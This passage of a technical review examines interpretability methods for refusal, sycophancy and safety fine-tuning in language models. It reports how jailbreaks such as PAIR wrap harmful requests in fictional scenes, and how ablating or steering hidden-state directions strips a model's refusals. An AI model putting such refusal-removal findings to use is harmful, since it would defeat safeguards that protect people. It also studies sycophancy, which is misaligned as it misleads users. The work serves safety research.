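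As a control, Kazei also averaged the refusal states without subtracting anything. The lens then gave only the generic sentence openers "As", "The", "There" and "In". The average contains whatever the states have in common, which at this position includes support for ordinary first words. Two of these four words also begin refusals, so finding "As" near the top of a list is weak evidence that a direction represents refusal. The classifier's list is more convincing because nearly all its top entries are refusal openers, and "The" and "In" are missing.

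### Comparison with sparse-autoencoder features

A sparse autoencoder provides thousands of learned directions, called features, many of which already have labels. A researcher can compute the cosine similarity between a component and each feature, or check which features are more active in one group of prompts than in another. Either method produces a ranked list of features. The researcher then uses their labels to label the component, so any mistakes in those labels carry over.

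Kazei used a public autoencoder with 32,768 features, of which 50 are active for any one hidden state. The refusal direction matched several features for polite or official language. One of them, feature 2191, makes the word "as" more likely. It was active in every refusal, but also in 49% of the wrong answers. Another had a clear list of apology words, including "Sorry" and "Oops", and was active in 97% of refusals. This list did not predict what the model would write when steered along the feature. None of the 60 replies began with "Sorry" or "Oops", and some began with "There".

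A missing match is also hard to interpret. The autoencoder was trained on the base model, which had not yet been tuned to follow instructions, and it reproduced only about half of the variance in the hidden states under study. A direction with no close match may lie in the half it did not reproduce.

Principal components and features also divide the space differently. The best combination of the 16 largest components in Kazei's analysis has a cosine similarity of 0.37 with feature 2191, so it captures 14% of the feature's squared length. Covering half of the feature took about 60 components. None of the large components resembles this feature, even though steering along it is enough to make the model begin a refusal, as explained below.

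### Descriptions written by another model

In the automated version of the first method, a researcher gives a language model texts marked with how strongly each token activates the direction, and the model writes a short description. A second model uses the description to predict the activations on new text. The description's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

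Cunningham and colleagues (2023) used this score for an early comparison in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. On a small Pythia model, sparse autoencoder features generally scored higher than principal components and random directions. However, the scoring method suits a feature that responds to one narrow thing and is otherwise zero. A principal component has a nonzero value at almost every token, and its positive and negative ends can mean different things, so a short description is likely to fit it poorly even if it carries useful information.

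Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) note in *AxBench*, a benchmark for detecting and steering concepts, that automated descriptions lean towards individual words and miss more abstract properties. This is a particular problem for behaviours, because a describing model could easily link a direction to the word "as" and miss that the whole reply is a refusal.

Wu and colleagues attribute the poor results of sparse autoencoders on their benchmark partly to such labels. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, support this explanation. When they selected and labelled features with a supervised procedure, sparse autoencoders steered nearly as well on the same benchmark as LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes relatively little compute.

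### A worked case: sycophancy

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with a user whether or not the user is right. *PCA-guided Activation Scaling for Monotonic Bidirectional Control over LLM Sycophancy* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) used PCA to control sycophancy, then interpreted the components with the logit lens.

Two hundred pairs of prompts were built from multiple-choice questions. One question asks what causes the seasons. In the sycophantic version, option A is the Earth's changing distance from the Sun, and the user says "I think the answer is (A)". In the honest version, option A is the tilt of the Earth's axis, and the user favours B. Both prompts end with the model's answer, "Answer: (A)", which agrees with the user's mistake only in the sycophantic version.

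Chen and colleagues subtracted the hidden states within each pair, centred the 200 differences and kept the largest $K$ components. They chose $K = 100$ for Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, and $K = 150$ for Gemma-2-9B. To steer a model, they split each hidden state, after subtracting the mean difference $\mu$, into a part $p$ inside the space of these components and a remainder $r$. They then rescaled the two parts by different amounts:

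$$h' = \mu + \beta^2 p + \beta r.$$

The part inside the space grows more than the rest when $\beta$ is above 1 and shrinks more when $\beta$ is below 1. The signs of the components don't matter.

The method controlled the rate of honest answers well. Across three models and three datasets, the rank correlation between $\beta$ and that rate averaged 0.92, compared with -0.12 for steering with the difference of means and 0.46 for placing example answers in the prompt. Raising $\beta$ increased honest answers by up to 13.5 percentage points on average. The effect also appeared in free-form answers, though with only 30 examples per test.

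The intervention's success is weak evidence that the top components represent sycophancy, because the intervention uses so many components. After centring, 200 differences span at most 199 dimensions. (Chen and colleagues also tried $K = 200$, one more than the data can supply.) The selected spaces include at least half of the available dimensions for Qwen and Llama and three quarters for Gemma, and these are the dimensions with the most variance. In Qwen, the 100 components hold about half of the squared length of each centred hidden state, compared with about 3% for a random space of the same size. The intervention therefore rescales a large part of the hidden state, and its success does not show that a few top components carry sycophancy.

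A second problem is that centring removes the average difference between the paired prompts, as in the earlier example with fictional frames. Here, that difference is the most direct estimate of the effect of sycophancy. The components may still overlap with it, but the procedure does not ensure this, and they may instead reflect the subject of the question or the wording of the options.

Changing the number of components, $K$, also reduced the average correlation from 0.92 to 0.09. $K$ was chosen using the AUC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen honest prompt has a larger share of its squared length inside the space than a randomly chosen sycophantic one. For Qwen at the chosen layer, the AUC hardly distinguished between the four values of $K$, at 0.93 or 0.94 for each. If the components isolated sycophancy, adding or removing some of the smaller ones should matter less.

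Chen and colleagues applied the logit lens to the ten largest components. They found analytical words such as "reasoning", "rationale", "formally" and "fact" at one end. The other end had words of agreement such as "indeed", "truly" and "sure", along with fragments of code such as "MockMvc" and ".DropDown". They conclude that the space mixes a sycophancy signal with noise.

The word lists are consistent with that conclusion, but also with others. Words such as "statement", "false" and "correct" are common in exam questions, and all the prompts came from exam questions. The sign of each component is arbitrary, so a pattern at the "positive" ends of many components means little unless the researchers fixed their orientation by a rule beforehand. In Gemma, the components come from layer 20 of 42, and the many layers after it could change their effect. The researchers applied the lens to ten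 components, but the intervention used 100 or 150.

### How components compare with other methods

Wu and colleagues tested a range of methods on 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, in two Gemma 2 models. For each concept, all methods that learn from examples trained on the same 144, half of which contained the concept. The detection score is the AUC for distinguishing new texts that contain the concept from those that don't, so guessing at random would score 0.5. For steering, a language model rated each reply from 0 to 2 on how well it included the concept, how well it followed the user's instruction and how fluent it was. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is low if any of them is low.

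| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| Direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse-autoencoder feature | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Same, with the feature selected by labels | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| PCA on differences between random pairs | 0.712 | 0.127 |
| First principal component | 0.652 | 0.105 |
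| Linear classifier | 0.940 | 0.098 |

The first component detects concepts better than chance but far worse than the difference of means, and steers less than half as well. This is partly because Wu and colleagues computed it using only texts that contained the concept and subtracted their mean, which removes most of what the texts have in common. However, they found no significant difference when they included texts without the concept. The gap between the two groups then adds to the variance, but other differences between the tokens are apparently larger. These may include massive activations, since the data came from all the tokens of each text.

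Good detection also does not guarantee good steering. The linear classifier is nearly the best method in the table at detection and the worst at steering. Counting words, without using the hidden states, gives a detection score of 0.914, so a good score here need not reflect how the model works. Kazei found a similar gap within one model. Two classifiers, one trained on the final hidden states before rescaling and the other after it, separated refusals from wrong answers about equally well. But a push along one classifier's direction changed the first word to a refusal opener in 41% of cases, and a push of the same size along the other's did so in 92%.

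*MIB* (Mueller et al., 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, more strictly tests whether a method can find the part of a hidden state that holds a specific variable in a computation. In one task, the model adds 17 and 25, and the variable is whether to carry a one. The researchers replace the part the method identified with the same part of the hidden state from 30 + 47, which has no carry. If the method found the right part, the model should answer 32 instead of 42. The score is the share of such swaps that have the predicted effect.

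PCA components generally did no better in this test than the plain coordinates of the hidden state, even though a procedure trained on the correct outcomes selected which components to swap. Because of that selection, a good score would show only that some combination of components held the variable, not that the first component did.

PCA does not come last in every such comparison. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) tests a method that divides hidden states into regions and finds separate directions in each. On multiple-choice questions, the method beat sparse autoencoders by up to 15 points, but it reportedly beat PCA only on Gemma. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that non-linear methods improved results substantially on the same benchmark. If a variable follows a curve through the space of hidden states, no single component will match it well.

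### What steering and ablation prove

If steering along a direction changes a behaviour, a push of that size is sufficient to change it, but the model may not normally use that direction, and other directions may have the same effect. Ablation tests whether the model depends on the direction for the prompts in the test. If ablation has no effect, the result is ambiguous, because the model may hold the same information elsewhere.

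In Kazei's experiments, several directions passed the same steering test. One came from a classifier, one was feature 2191, and one came from a direct search for the vector that most increased the probability of a refusal opener. The angles between them ranged from 50 to 81 degrees. Kazei scaled each direction to about the length of the last prompt token's hidden state and added it to that state. With any of them, at least 92% of replies to questions the model had previously got wrong began with a refusal opener. This supports Barez and colleagues' warning that a direction with a strong effect may not be the model's only representation of a behaviour.

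The effect was also narrower than "refusal". On 30 such questions, steering along the classifier's direction made 97% of replies begin with a refusal opener, but only 30% went on to refuse. The others began with "As of 2024" and then gave an answer. Forcing the reply to begin with "As", without changing any hidden state, produced refusals in 37% of cases. The samples are too small to distinguish the two rates. "Begins the reply like a refusal" would describe this direction more accurately than "refusal".

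### Why the control is a random direction

A large enough push in any direction will change a model's behaviour. Before the output, the model rescales the hidden state to a standard size, so a large added vector crowds out what was there. Suppose the added vector is at right angles to the hidden state, as a random direction nearly is, and $k$ times as long. The cosine similarity between the old and new states is then

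$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+k^2}}.$$

This is 0.96 for $k = 0.3$ and 0.74 for $k = 0.9$, but only 0.12 for $k = 8$. At $k = 8$, little of the original state remains, whichever direction the researcher chose.

Pushing along random directions of equal length shows how much of an effect comes from the size of the push. Kazei used three random directions as controls, along with a direction from a classifier trained on shuffled labels. At 0.3 times the length of the hidden state, pushing Qwen3-1.7B away from refusal along the three real directions left 6 to 12 of 30 refusals in place, while the controls left 29 or 30. Pushing toward refusal turned up to 30% of wrong answers into refusals along the real directions and at most 13% along the controls.

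At a higher strength, 1.2 times the length of the hidden state, one of the three random directions turned 16 of 30 refusals into wrong answers. In Llama-3.2-3B, where the strongest push was about eight times the length of the state, steering towards refusal made the model refuse 9 of 12 questions it had previously answered wrongly, but steering away from refusal made it refuse 10 of them. A study that steered only towards refusal could have reported a strong refusal direction.

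Korznikov and colleagues (2025) found in *The Rogue Scalpel* that steering along random directions made several chat models comply with some harmful requests they would otherwise have refused. A fall in refusals after steering along a component is therefore weak evidence for the label "refusal" unless it is clearly larger than the fall from steering along random directions.

Ablation needs a different control, because removing a random direction changes very little. In a space of 3,584 dimensions, a hidden state's projection onto a random direction is typically about one sixtieth of the state's length, whereas ablating a large component can remove most of the state. A fair comparison would match the size of the change, for instance by removing the same length along other directions in which the data vary strongly. The sycophancy study needs a control of this kind too. Chen and colleagues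 varied the layer, the number of components and the scaling, and tried each of the two parts alone, but they did not replace the PCA space with a random one.

### Why the effect must be specific

An intervention can also change the target behaviour by damaging the model more generally. Chen and colleagues tried keeping only the part of the hidden state inside the PCA space. Sycophantic answers fell by up to 35.8 points on average, more than twice the fall with the full method. But in some tests at high strength, honest answers almost disappeared too, and nearly all replies fell into a third category for other answers and refusals. Counting only sycophantic answers would have made this breakdown look like the best result.

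One way to test a label is to measure behaviours that should not change if the label is correct. Kazei steered Qwen3-1.7B towards refusal on 30 questions that it had answered correctly. At a steering strength of 0.9 times the length of the hidden state, only 57% of the answers were still correct, while 30% were wrong and at most 14% had become refusals. The direction therefore affected factual accuracy as well as refusal at this strength. At 0.3 times the length, 87% of the answers stayed correct, but the direction also produced far fewer refusals on questions that the model had got wrong.

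### The subspace-patching illusion

Even a specific effect of the right size can give a false picture of how the model works. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) describe one way this happens in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* Their subject is patching, the kind of swap used in the addition example above. To patch along a unit vector $v$, a researcher replaces one prompt's projection onto $v$ with the projection from another prompt:

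$$h' = h + (v^\top h_{\text{other}} - v^\top h)\,v.$$

Suppose a hidden state has three coordinates $(a, b, c)$, and the rest of the model computes $2b + c$. For every prompt, $a$ and $c$ are both 1 if some property is present and both -1 if it is absent, while $b$ is always 0. The output therefore varies only because of $c$, since $a$ has no effect on it and $b$ would affect it but never varies.

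Now patch along $v = (1,1,0)/\sqrt{2}$, which leaves out $c$ entirely. The original prompt lacks the property, so its state is $(-1,0,-1)$, and the other prompt's state is $(1,0,1)$. Their projections onto $v$ are $-1/\sqrt{2}$ and $1/\sqrt{2}$, so the patched state is

$$(-1,0,-1) + \sqrt{2}\,v = (0,1,-1).$$

The output changes from -1 to $2 - 1 = 1$, as if the property were present, which misleadingly suggests that $v$ holds the property. Patching $a$ alone does not change the output, because the output does not depend on $a$, and neither does patching $b$ alone, because $b$ is 0 in both prompts. Patching $v$ changes the output because $a$ detects the property and the patch carries the difference over into $b$, a pathway that the model never uses on real prompts. Makelov and colleagues also found this effect in real models, in tasks that involved identifying a name in a sentence and recalling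 facts.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) dispute this interpretation in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that the definition of an illusion is too broad because it also covers some intuitive and desirable explanations. They also attribute the illusions found in real models to the way Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. Both sides accept the arithmetic of such examples but disagree about how often a successful patch misleads in practice.

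Principal components are less prone to the simplest form of the problem than directions trained to have a large effect. In the example, $b$ has no variance, so no component with positive variance can include it. The first component, $(1,0,1)/\sqrt{2}$, includes the coordinate the model uses, but half of its squared length lies along $a$, which the model does not use. Steering removes this protection when it pushes a hidden state well beyond the range of real prompts, because later layers may then respond in ways they never do in normal use. Researchers can check for this by keeping the push within the range of projections that real prompts produce.

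## Refusal, hypothetical framing and role-play in what safety fine-tuning changes

The claim that principal directions correspond to refusal, hypothetical framing and role-play comes mainly from one paper, *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment* (Pan et al., ICML 2025). Pan and colleagues looked for the three behaviours in the change that safety fine-tuning makes to a model's hidden states. They have fairly good evidence for a component connected with refusal or harm, but their evidence for hypothetical framing and role-play comes mostly from the words of a single prompt.

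### The model and the training data

Pan and colleagues started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a chat model with 32 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers. Meta had already trained it to refuse many harmful requests, so the new training mainly taught it to refuse jailbreaks that had previously worked.

The training data contained 1,300 harmful and 1,300 harmless prompts. Some of the harmful prompts were plain requests from two public collections. The rest were jailbreaks the researchers made by applying several attack methods to the same set of requests. One method, PAIR, has a language model rewrite a request repeatedly until the target model answers it, and often places the request in an imaginary scene. The harmless prompts came from OR-Bench, a collection of acceptable requests that chat models tend to refuse by mistake.

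The researchers applied the attack methods only to harmful prompts, so in their data an elaborate fictional scene, a role such as "experimental ChatGPT" or a dictated opening went together with harmful requests. A model could learn to refuse prompts with these features instead of learning to recognise the harmful request, and the analysis could not easily show which it had learned.

The model was trained in two ways. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce a target output for each prompt. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses a preferred and a rejected reply to each prompt and trains the model to make the preferred one more likely. The preferred reply was a refusal for harmful prompts and a helpful answer for harmless ones. Training made one pass through the data in batches of 24, or about 108 updates.

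The average harmfulness of the model's replies to jailbreaks fell from 0.65 to 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. Its refusal accuracy on harmful and harmless prompts combined rose to 90%.

### From a change to a list of components

At every layer, Pan and colleagues recorded the hidden state at the first generated token, before and after training. They fitted the map $Wh + b$ described earlier by minimising the sum of squared errors, then applied SVD to $W - I$. With $u_k$ and $v_k$ as the left and right singular vectors, the fitted change for one prompt is

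$$h^{\text{after}} - h^{\text{before}} \approx b + \sum_k \sigma_k\,(v_k^\top h^{\text{before}})\,u_k.$$

The paper's components are the $v_k$, and a label such as L14-C2 means the second component at layer 14. Each $v_k$ measures a property of the old hidden state, and the matching $u_k$ is the direction in which training moves the state in response. The offset $b$ is the same for every prompt, so a change that training makes uniformly need not appear in any component.

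This affects what an ablation can test. Suppose training adds 2 to the second coordinate of a hidden state whenever the first coordinate is 1, so that $(1,0)$ becomes $(1,2)$. Then $v_1 = (1,0)$ and $u_1 = (0,1)$. Ablating $v_1$ from the new state leaves $(0,2)$. This removes the cue that the model learned to respond to but keeps all of the response that training added.

To measure how many components matter, the researchers computed an effective rank, the smallest $k$ for which

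$$\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k}\sigma_i^2}{\sum_i \sigma_i^2} \ge \tau,$$

where $\tau$ is a chosen threshold. For the supervised model, the effective rank was 1 throughout the first ten layers at every threshold they tried. It then rose to a peak around layer 20 and fell back to 1 at the last layer. For the DPO model, it kept rising to the end. They describe this measure as the share of variance in the change, but that would be exact only if the hidden states varied equally in all directions, which they don't.

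### The first component and refusal

Pan and colleagues tested whether a component predicts refusal by using it as the weights of a linear classifier that separates refusals from compliant replies. The first component did about as well as the refusal direction in later layers, but worse in early layers. Accuracy stopped improving after about layer 15, although the predictions continued to grow more confident.

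The researchers ran the same test on components taken directly from the trained model's hidden states. Even the most accurate component at each layer failed to predict refusal, although picking the best one favours components that score well by chance. This suggests that the decomposition of $W - I$ captures something that an ordinary decomposition of the hidden states misses.

When the researchers removed L25-C1, the first component at layer 25, from the fine-tuned model's hidden states, the model completely lost its ability to refuse. It could still predict ordinary text. Its perplexity (a measure of prediction error, where lower is better) on general instruction-following examples rose from 6.59 to 7.04, compared with 7.10 for the original Llama model.

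However, this component is not "the refusal direction". Pan and colleagues report that every component they found had a cosine similarity near zero with the refusal direction. They suggest that the refusal direction is a mixture of several safety directions. That is possible, but it would limit how small the similarities can be. A unit vector spread evenly over 100 perpendicular components has a cosine similarity of 0.1 with each. If the similarities were all around 0.02, those 100 components would account for only 4% of the refusal direction's squared length.

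Linear regression offers another explanation. Suppose each hidden state is $t\mu$ plus noise with covariance $S$, where $t$ is $+1$ for refused prompts and $-1$ for the same number of answered ones. The refusal direction is then proportional to $\mu$. If training shifts each state by $tu$, the best-fitting map is

$$W - I = u\,\mu^\top (S + \mu\mu^\top)^{-1},$$

and its only component is proportional to $S^{-1}\mu$. Regression gives more weight to coordinates with little noise. With $\mu = (3, 0.3)$ and noise variances of 100 and 1, the component points along $(0.03, 0.3)$ and has a cosine similarity of only 0.2 with the refusal direction. It is nevertheless the better classifier of the two. In a space of 4,096 dimensions with very unequal variances, the similarity could easily be much lower. Near-zero similarity is therefore compatible with a single refusal signal and does not by itself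 show that there are several.

### Refusing a request or calling it unsafe

It is not entirely clear what the supervised model learned to do, because Pan and colleagues describe its training in two ways. In the main text, they write that they trained it to generate refusals for harmful queries. In the appendix, they describe training it to label harmful prompts "unsafe" and harmless prompts "safe". These are different tasks, since a model can classify a request as unsafe and still answer it.

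The distinction matters because the ablations of individual components used the supervised model. If its target outputs were the two labels, L25-C1 may encode a classification of the prompt, and "loses its ability to refuse" may mean that the model stops writing "unsafe". An effective rank of 1 at the last layer would fit this reading, since a choice between two words needs only one direction. The researchers attribute the DPO model's higher rank to its more diverse outputs, which also fits.

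Their description of the first component also alternates between refusal and harm. They report that it predicts refusal, but the words most relevant to it at layer 14 include "divisive" and "ideologies", and they conclude that it relates mainly to harmful subjects. The model's mistakes could help to show which description is right. When the model refuses a harmless request or answers a harmful one, a component for refusal should follow the reply, whereas a component for harm should follow the content of the request. With 90% accuracy, the model should make enough mistakes for this test.

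### Partial relevance propagation

To label the smaller components, Pan and colleagues adapted layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that divides a network's output among its inputs. Their version, partial layer-wise relevance propagation, instead divides the projection onto a chosen direction.

1. Run the prompt through the model and project the hidden state at the chosen layer onto $v$. The squared projection, $(v^\top h)^2$, is the total relevance.
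2. Pass this total back through the network, one operation at a time. At a linear layer, each input receives a share in proportion to its contribution to the output.
3. Continue to the token embeddings, the vectors with which the model first represents the tokens. Add up the relevance of all the coordinates of each embedding to get one score per token.

For a linear layer with inputs $z_i$, weights $w_{ij}$ and outputs $z_j$, the rule in the second step is

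$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_i w_{ij}}{z_j + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(z_j)}\,R_j,$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small number that prevents division by zero. Suppose two inputs contribute 6 and $-2$ to a projection of 4. The total relevance is 16, the first input receives $(6/4) \times 16 = 24$, and the second receives $(-2/4) \times 16 = -8$. The scores still add up to 16.

The same procedure can link components in different layers. The researchers stopped the backward pass at an earlier layer, wrote the hidden state there as a combination of that layer's leading components, and divided the relevance among them, averaging the results over the training prompts. In most layers, a component received most of its relevance from its counterpart in the layer before, as L20-C1 did from L19-C1. In the early layers, components received relevance from several earlier ones.

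Squaring the projection makes these scores harder to interpret because it discards the sign. In the example, a projection of $-4$ built from contributions of $-6$ and 2 would produce the same scores of 24 and $-8$. A negative score means an input brings the projection closer to zero, which could make refusal more or less likely depending on which side of zero the refused prompts lie.

The scores are also approximations. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) proves that, at a linear layer with $\epsilon = 0$, the rule is equivalent to multiplying each input by its gradient. A gradient describes the effect of a very small change, but deleting a word from a prompt is a large change.

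Attention adds a further difficulty because it multiplies quantities that both depend on the prompt. AttnLRP, the implementation Pan and colleagues adopted, splits relevance equally between two multiplied quantities. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that the result can depend on the order of multiplication. For $2 \times 3 \times 4 = 24$, multiplying the first two numbers first gives relevances of 6, 6 and 12, while multiplying the last two first gives 12, 6 and 6. Setting any of the three numbers to zero would reduce the product by 24, so by that test they matter equally.

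You et al. also compared relevance scores with the effect of removing inputs from BERT, an older language model, on film-review datasets. A simpler method that ignores the attention weights matched these effects better than AttnLRP did, especially in middle and late layers. They did not test Llama, but the result is a good reason to check important scores by removing the corresponding words. This would take very little computation for a short prompt and a handful of components.

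### The labels at layer 14

Pan and colleagues illustrate their labels with the handcrafted jailbreak from the first part, which combines a ChatGPT persona, a fictional study and a dictated opening. The table shows the words with the highest relevance in this prompt and each component's relevance to L25-C1, the later component that the researchers connect with refusal.

| Component | Most relevant words or word pieces | Interpretation | Relevance to L25-C1 |
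|---|---|---|---|
| L14-C1 | "divisive", "ideologies", "PT", "not" | Harmful subject | 0.517 |
| L14-C2 | "Imagine", "fictional", "hypothetical" | Hypothetical framing | -0.108 |
| L14-C5 | "Chat", "G", "PT" | ChatGPT, linked to role-play | 0.094 |
| L14-C6 | "happy", "help", "Imagine" | Dictated opening in an imagined scene | 0.086 |

L14-C2 has the most natural label of the smaller components, since all three of its words set up a hypothetical scene, but a comparison in the paper weakens that label. When the researchers applied relevance propagation to the whole hidden state at layer 14, without selecting a direction, the top words were "hypothetical", "divisive", "Imagine" and "promotes". Two of these, "hypothetical" and "Imagine", are also among L14-C2's three words, so they may rank highly for many directions at this layer.

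The logit lens gives a completely different list for L14-C2, including "safety", "help", "happy" and "divisive". Pan and colleagues prefer their own method, relevance propagation, because a direction in the middle of the network need not resemble the output vocabulary. That objection is fair, but it leaves relevance propagation as the only support for this label.

They interpret the score of -0.108 to mean that hypothetical framing makes refusal less likely, which would explain why such framing works in jailbreaks. However, the score is an average of relevances to a squared projection, and half of the training prompts were harmless. If harmless and harmful prompts lie on opposite sides of zero, moving the projection towards zero makes a harmful prompt look safer and a harmless one look more dangerous. Both effects reduce the squared projection, so the sign of the average can't be used to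 tell them apart.

The role-play label is even weaker. L14-C5 responds to the word "ChatGPT", and Pan and colleagues connect it with role-play because role-playing jailbreaks often mention ChatGPT. The component could just as well represent the name of a well-known product, or AI systems as a topic. The fragment "PT" is also among the top words for L14-C1, so it isn't specific to L14-C5.

Simple tests could separate these readings. A component for role-play should activate when a user asks the model to speak as a pirate, but not when a user asks which company makes ChatGPT. A component for hypothetical framing should activate on a harmless bedtime story. The paper contains no such tests, and the training data could not provide them because its role-play and hypothetical framings came with harmful requests.

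### Ablating L14-C6

Pan and colleagues individually ablated only one of these smaller components, L14-C6. They noticed that its top words match a pattern common in PAIR jailbreaks, which set a harmful request in an imagined scene and tell the model to begin its reply agreeably. When they removed L14-C6 during generation, the fine-tuned model stopped refusing PAIR prompts but still refused the other types of attack.

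This is better evidence than a list of words, because the researchers predicted a specific effect from the label and then found it. But the effect concerns only one family of jailbreaks, so it isn't evidence for hypothetical framing or role-play in general.

Moderate damage to the model's safety training in general could also explain the specific effect, because it would show up first on PAIR prompts if refusal of those prompts is the most fragile. PAIR was harder for the model to learn to refuse than the other standard attacks. With 80 training examples of each attack, 12% of PAIR prompts still got past the model, compared with 3% or fewer for the three other attacks in the same comparison. The ablation did have some wider effect, since perplexity rose from 6.59 to 7.32, more than after the ablation of L25-C1.

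Pan and colleagues report no control with random directions. A more demanding control for an ablation would remove other components of layer 14, such as L14-C2 and L14-C5, by the same amount. If the model still refused PAIR prompts after those ablations, the label of L14-C6 would be much better supported.

They also removed most of the smaller components together, keeping those whose correlation with harmfulness was above 0.7. Refusal fell, which they take as evidence that the smaller components support the first one. However, removing the smaller components moved the projections onto the first component away from those of harmless prompts, while rewording jailbreaks to avoid the most relevant words moved them towards those of harmless prompts and also reduced refusal. Refusal therefore does not consistently rise or fall with this projection. Removing so many components at once may have pushed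 the hidden states outside the range in which the projection is informative.

### The theorem about useful components

Pan and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect every component to be meaningful. Their theorem states that if training has converged, each direction in the learned change contributes to the training objective. However, their proof does not establish this, and they acknowledge that a direction could contribute without being interpretable to a person.

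Let $J(\theta)$ be the training objective for parameters $\theta$, with larger values being better. The proof assumes that the trained parameters $\theta^*$ come within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible value:

$$J(\theta^*) \ge \sup_\theta J(\theta) - \varepsilon.$$

The paper then supposes that the change includes a useless direction. Removing that direction gives new parameters $\tilde\theta$ that produce the same outputs on the training data, so $J(\tilde\theta) = J(\theta^*)$. According to the paper, this contradicts convergence.

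If the two objectives are equal, there is no contradiction, because $\tilde\theta$ is then also within $\varepsilon$ of the best value and both sets of parameters satisfy the assumption. For example, suppose a model uses only the first coordinate of a hidden state, and training moves the second coordinate from 0 to 5. This changes neither the outputs nor the objective. A contradiction would require a penalty for unnecessary changes, so that removing the useless direction improved the objective, and $J$ includes no such penalty.

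Safety fine-tuning could plausibly also change hidden states in ways that serve no purpose. Many computations share the same weights, so an update that improves one can shift hidden states elsewhere as a side effect.

The theorem has a second problem. Under its definition, a direction $v$ is useful if there are two prompts whose hidden states differ by an exact positive multiple of $v$, and the second prompt is more likely to lead to the desired output. A finite set of real prompts will almost never contain a pair whose hidden states differ exactly along a given direction in 4,096 dimensions, so nearly every direction would count as useless.

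The proof's failure does not affect the measurements, but it means each component needs its own evidence before anyone labels it, since training can produce components that do nothing.

### Too few prompts to determine the map

The training set is too small to determine the map uniquely. Each coordinate of the new hidden state requires 4,096 weights and one offset, but there are only 2,600 hidden states to fit them to, one for each prompt. After centring, these states span at most 2,599 dimensions, so the data contain no information about at least 1,497 others, and infinitely many maps fit them equally well.

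A two-dimensional example shows how the choice among them can decide the components. Suppose every hidden state lies on the line $(t, 0)$ and training moves it to $(1.1t, 0)$. The data determine what the map does along the first coordinate but not along the second. Two perfect fits are

$$W_A = \begin{pmatrix} 1.1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_B = \begin{pmatrix} 1.1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

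$W_A$ leaves unseen directions unchanged. $W_B$ is the solution with the smallest entries, which standard least-squares software often returns. The first component of $W_A - I$ is $(1,0)$, with a singular value of 0.1. The first component of $W_B - I$ is $(0,1)$, with a singular value of 1, even though no hidden state varied in that direction.

Pan and colleagues state the quantity they minimised, but not how they solved the problem or whether they added a penalty to select one solution. If they had used the solution with the smallest entries, $W - I$ would have at least 1,497 singular values of 1 or more. For the first component alone to reach a threshold of 90%, its singular value would then have to be at least 116, which is unlikely after about 108 small updates. Yet the supervised model had an effective rank of 1 in the early layers, so the researchers probably used a method that keeps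 $W$ close to $I$ in unseen directions, such as fitting the change directly or starting an iterative fit from $W = I$. Anyone repeating the analysis would need to get this detail from the paper's released code.

Even with a sensible choice for the unseen directions, the map can fit the noise in the 2,600 prompts exactly. If hidden states vary by only 0.01 along some direction, and a change of 0.1 happens to accompany that variation, the fitted map has a stretch of 10 there. Such a direction could rank above one with a real but more moderate effect. Testing whether the change is approximately linear also requires new prompts, because an affine map can generally fit any set of changes exactly when there are fewer training prompts than dimensions.

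This concern applies less to L25-C1, because ablating it had a large and relevant effect. It applies much more to the smaller components at layer 14, and those with nearly equal singular values may also mix with each other differently from one sample of prompts to another. Fitting the map separately on two halves of the prompts would show whether L14-C2, L14-C5 and L14-C6 appear in both.

### Related tests of changes after training

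No one seems to have published a replication of the $W - I$ analysis. Later work cites the analysis mainly for its broader conclusion. For example, *Before the Last Token* (2026) lists it among studies that argue that refusal involves more than one direction.

The closest independent test is Nakamura's *Measuring Alignment-Induced Activation Shifts Correctly* (2026), which compared the base and chat versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B. For each of 200 harmful requests, Nakamura subtracted the base model's hidden state at the last prompt token from the chat model's, then applied SVD directly to the differences. This avoids the underdetermined map, but the differences capture everything the model learned between the two versions, and safety is only part of that.

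The prompt format greatly affected the results. Chat models normally receive a request inside a template that marks the user's turn, while base models receive plain text. When Nakamura compared the models in their usual formats, the effective rank was 2.0 to 3.9 times as high as when both received the template. Pan and colleagues compared two versions of a chat model, so they probably avoided this problem.

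Even with the same format for both models, the first component mainly reflected a change common to harmful and harmless requests, and was not a refusal direction. Its cosine similarity with the refusal direction, averaged over layers, was 0.34 for Llama, 0.39 for Gemma and 0.18 for Qwen. After Nakamura subtracted the average change for harmless requests, the values rose to 0.77, 0.86 and 0.50.

This improvement depends on labels, because the researcher has to know which requests are harmless. Part of it also follows from the arithmetic. If $r_{\text{chat}}$ and $r_{\text{base}}$ are the differences of means between harmful and harmless requests in the two models, the average of the corrected changes is

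$$r_{\text{chat}} - r_{\text{base}}.$$

The first principal component of uncentred data tends to point along the mean when the mean is large. Nakamura compared this component with $r_{\text{chat}}$. If the base model hardly separates the two groups along $r_{\text{chat}}$, the component will align with it almost automatically.

Nakamura also ablated components across a band of middle layers and counted how many of 100 new harmful requests the model refused. Nakamura computed these components from the changes before subtracting the harmless average.

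| Model | No ablation | First three components | Three random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 97% | 80% | 94% |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 99% | 0% | 99% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 96% | 54% | 95% |

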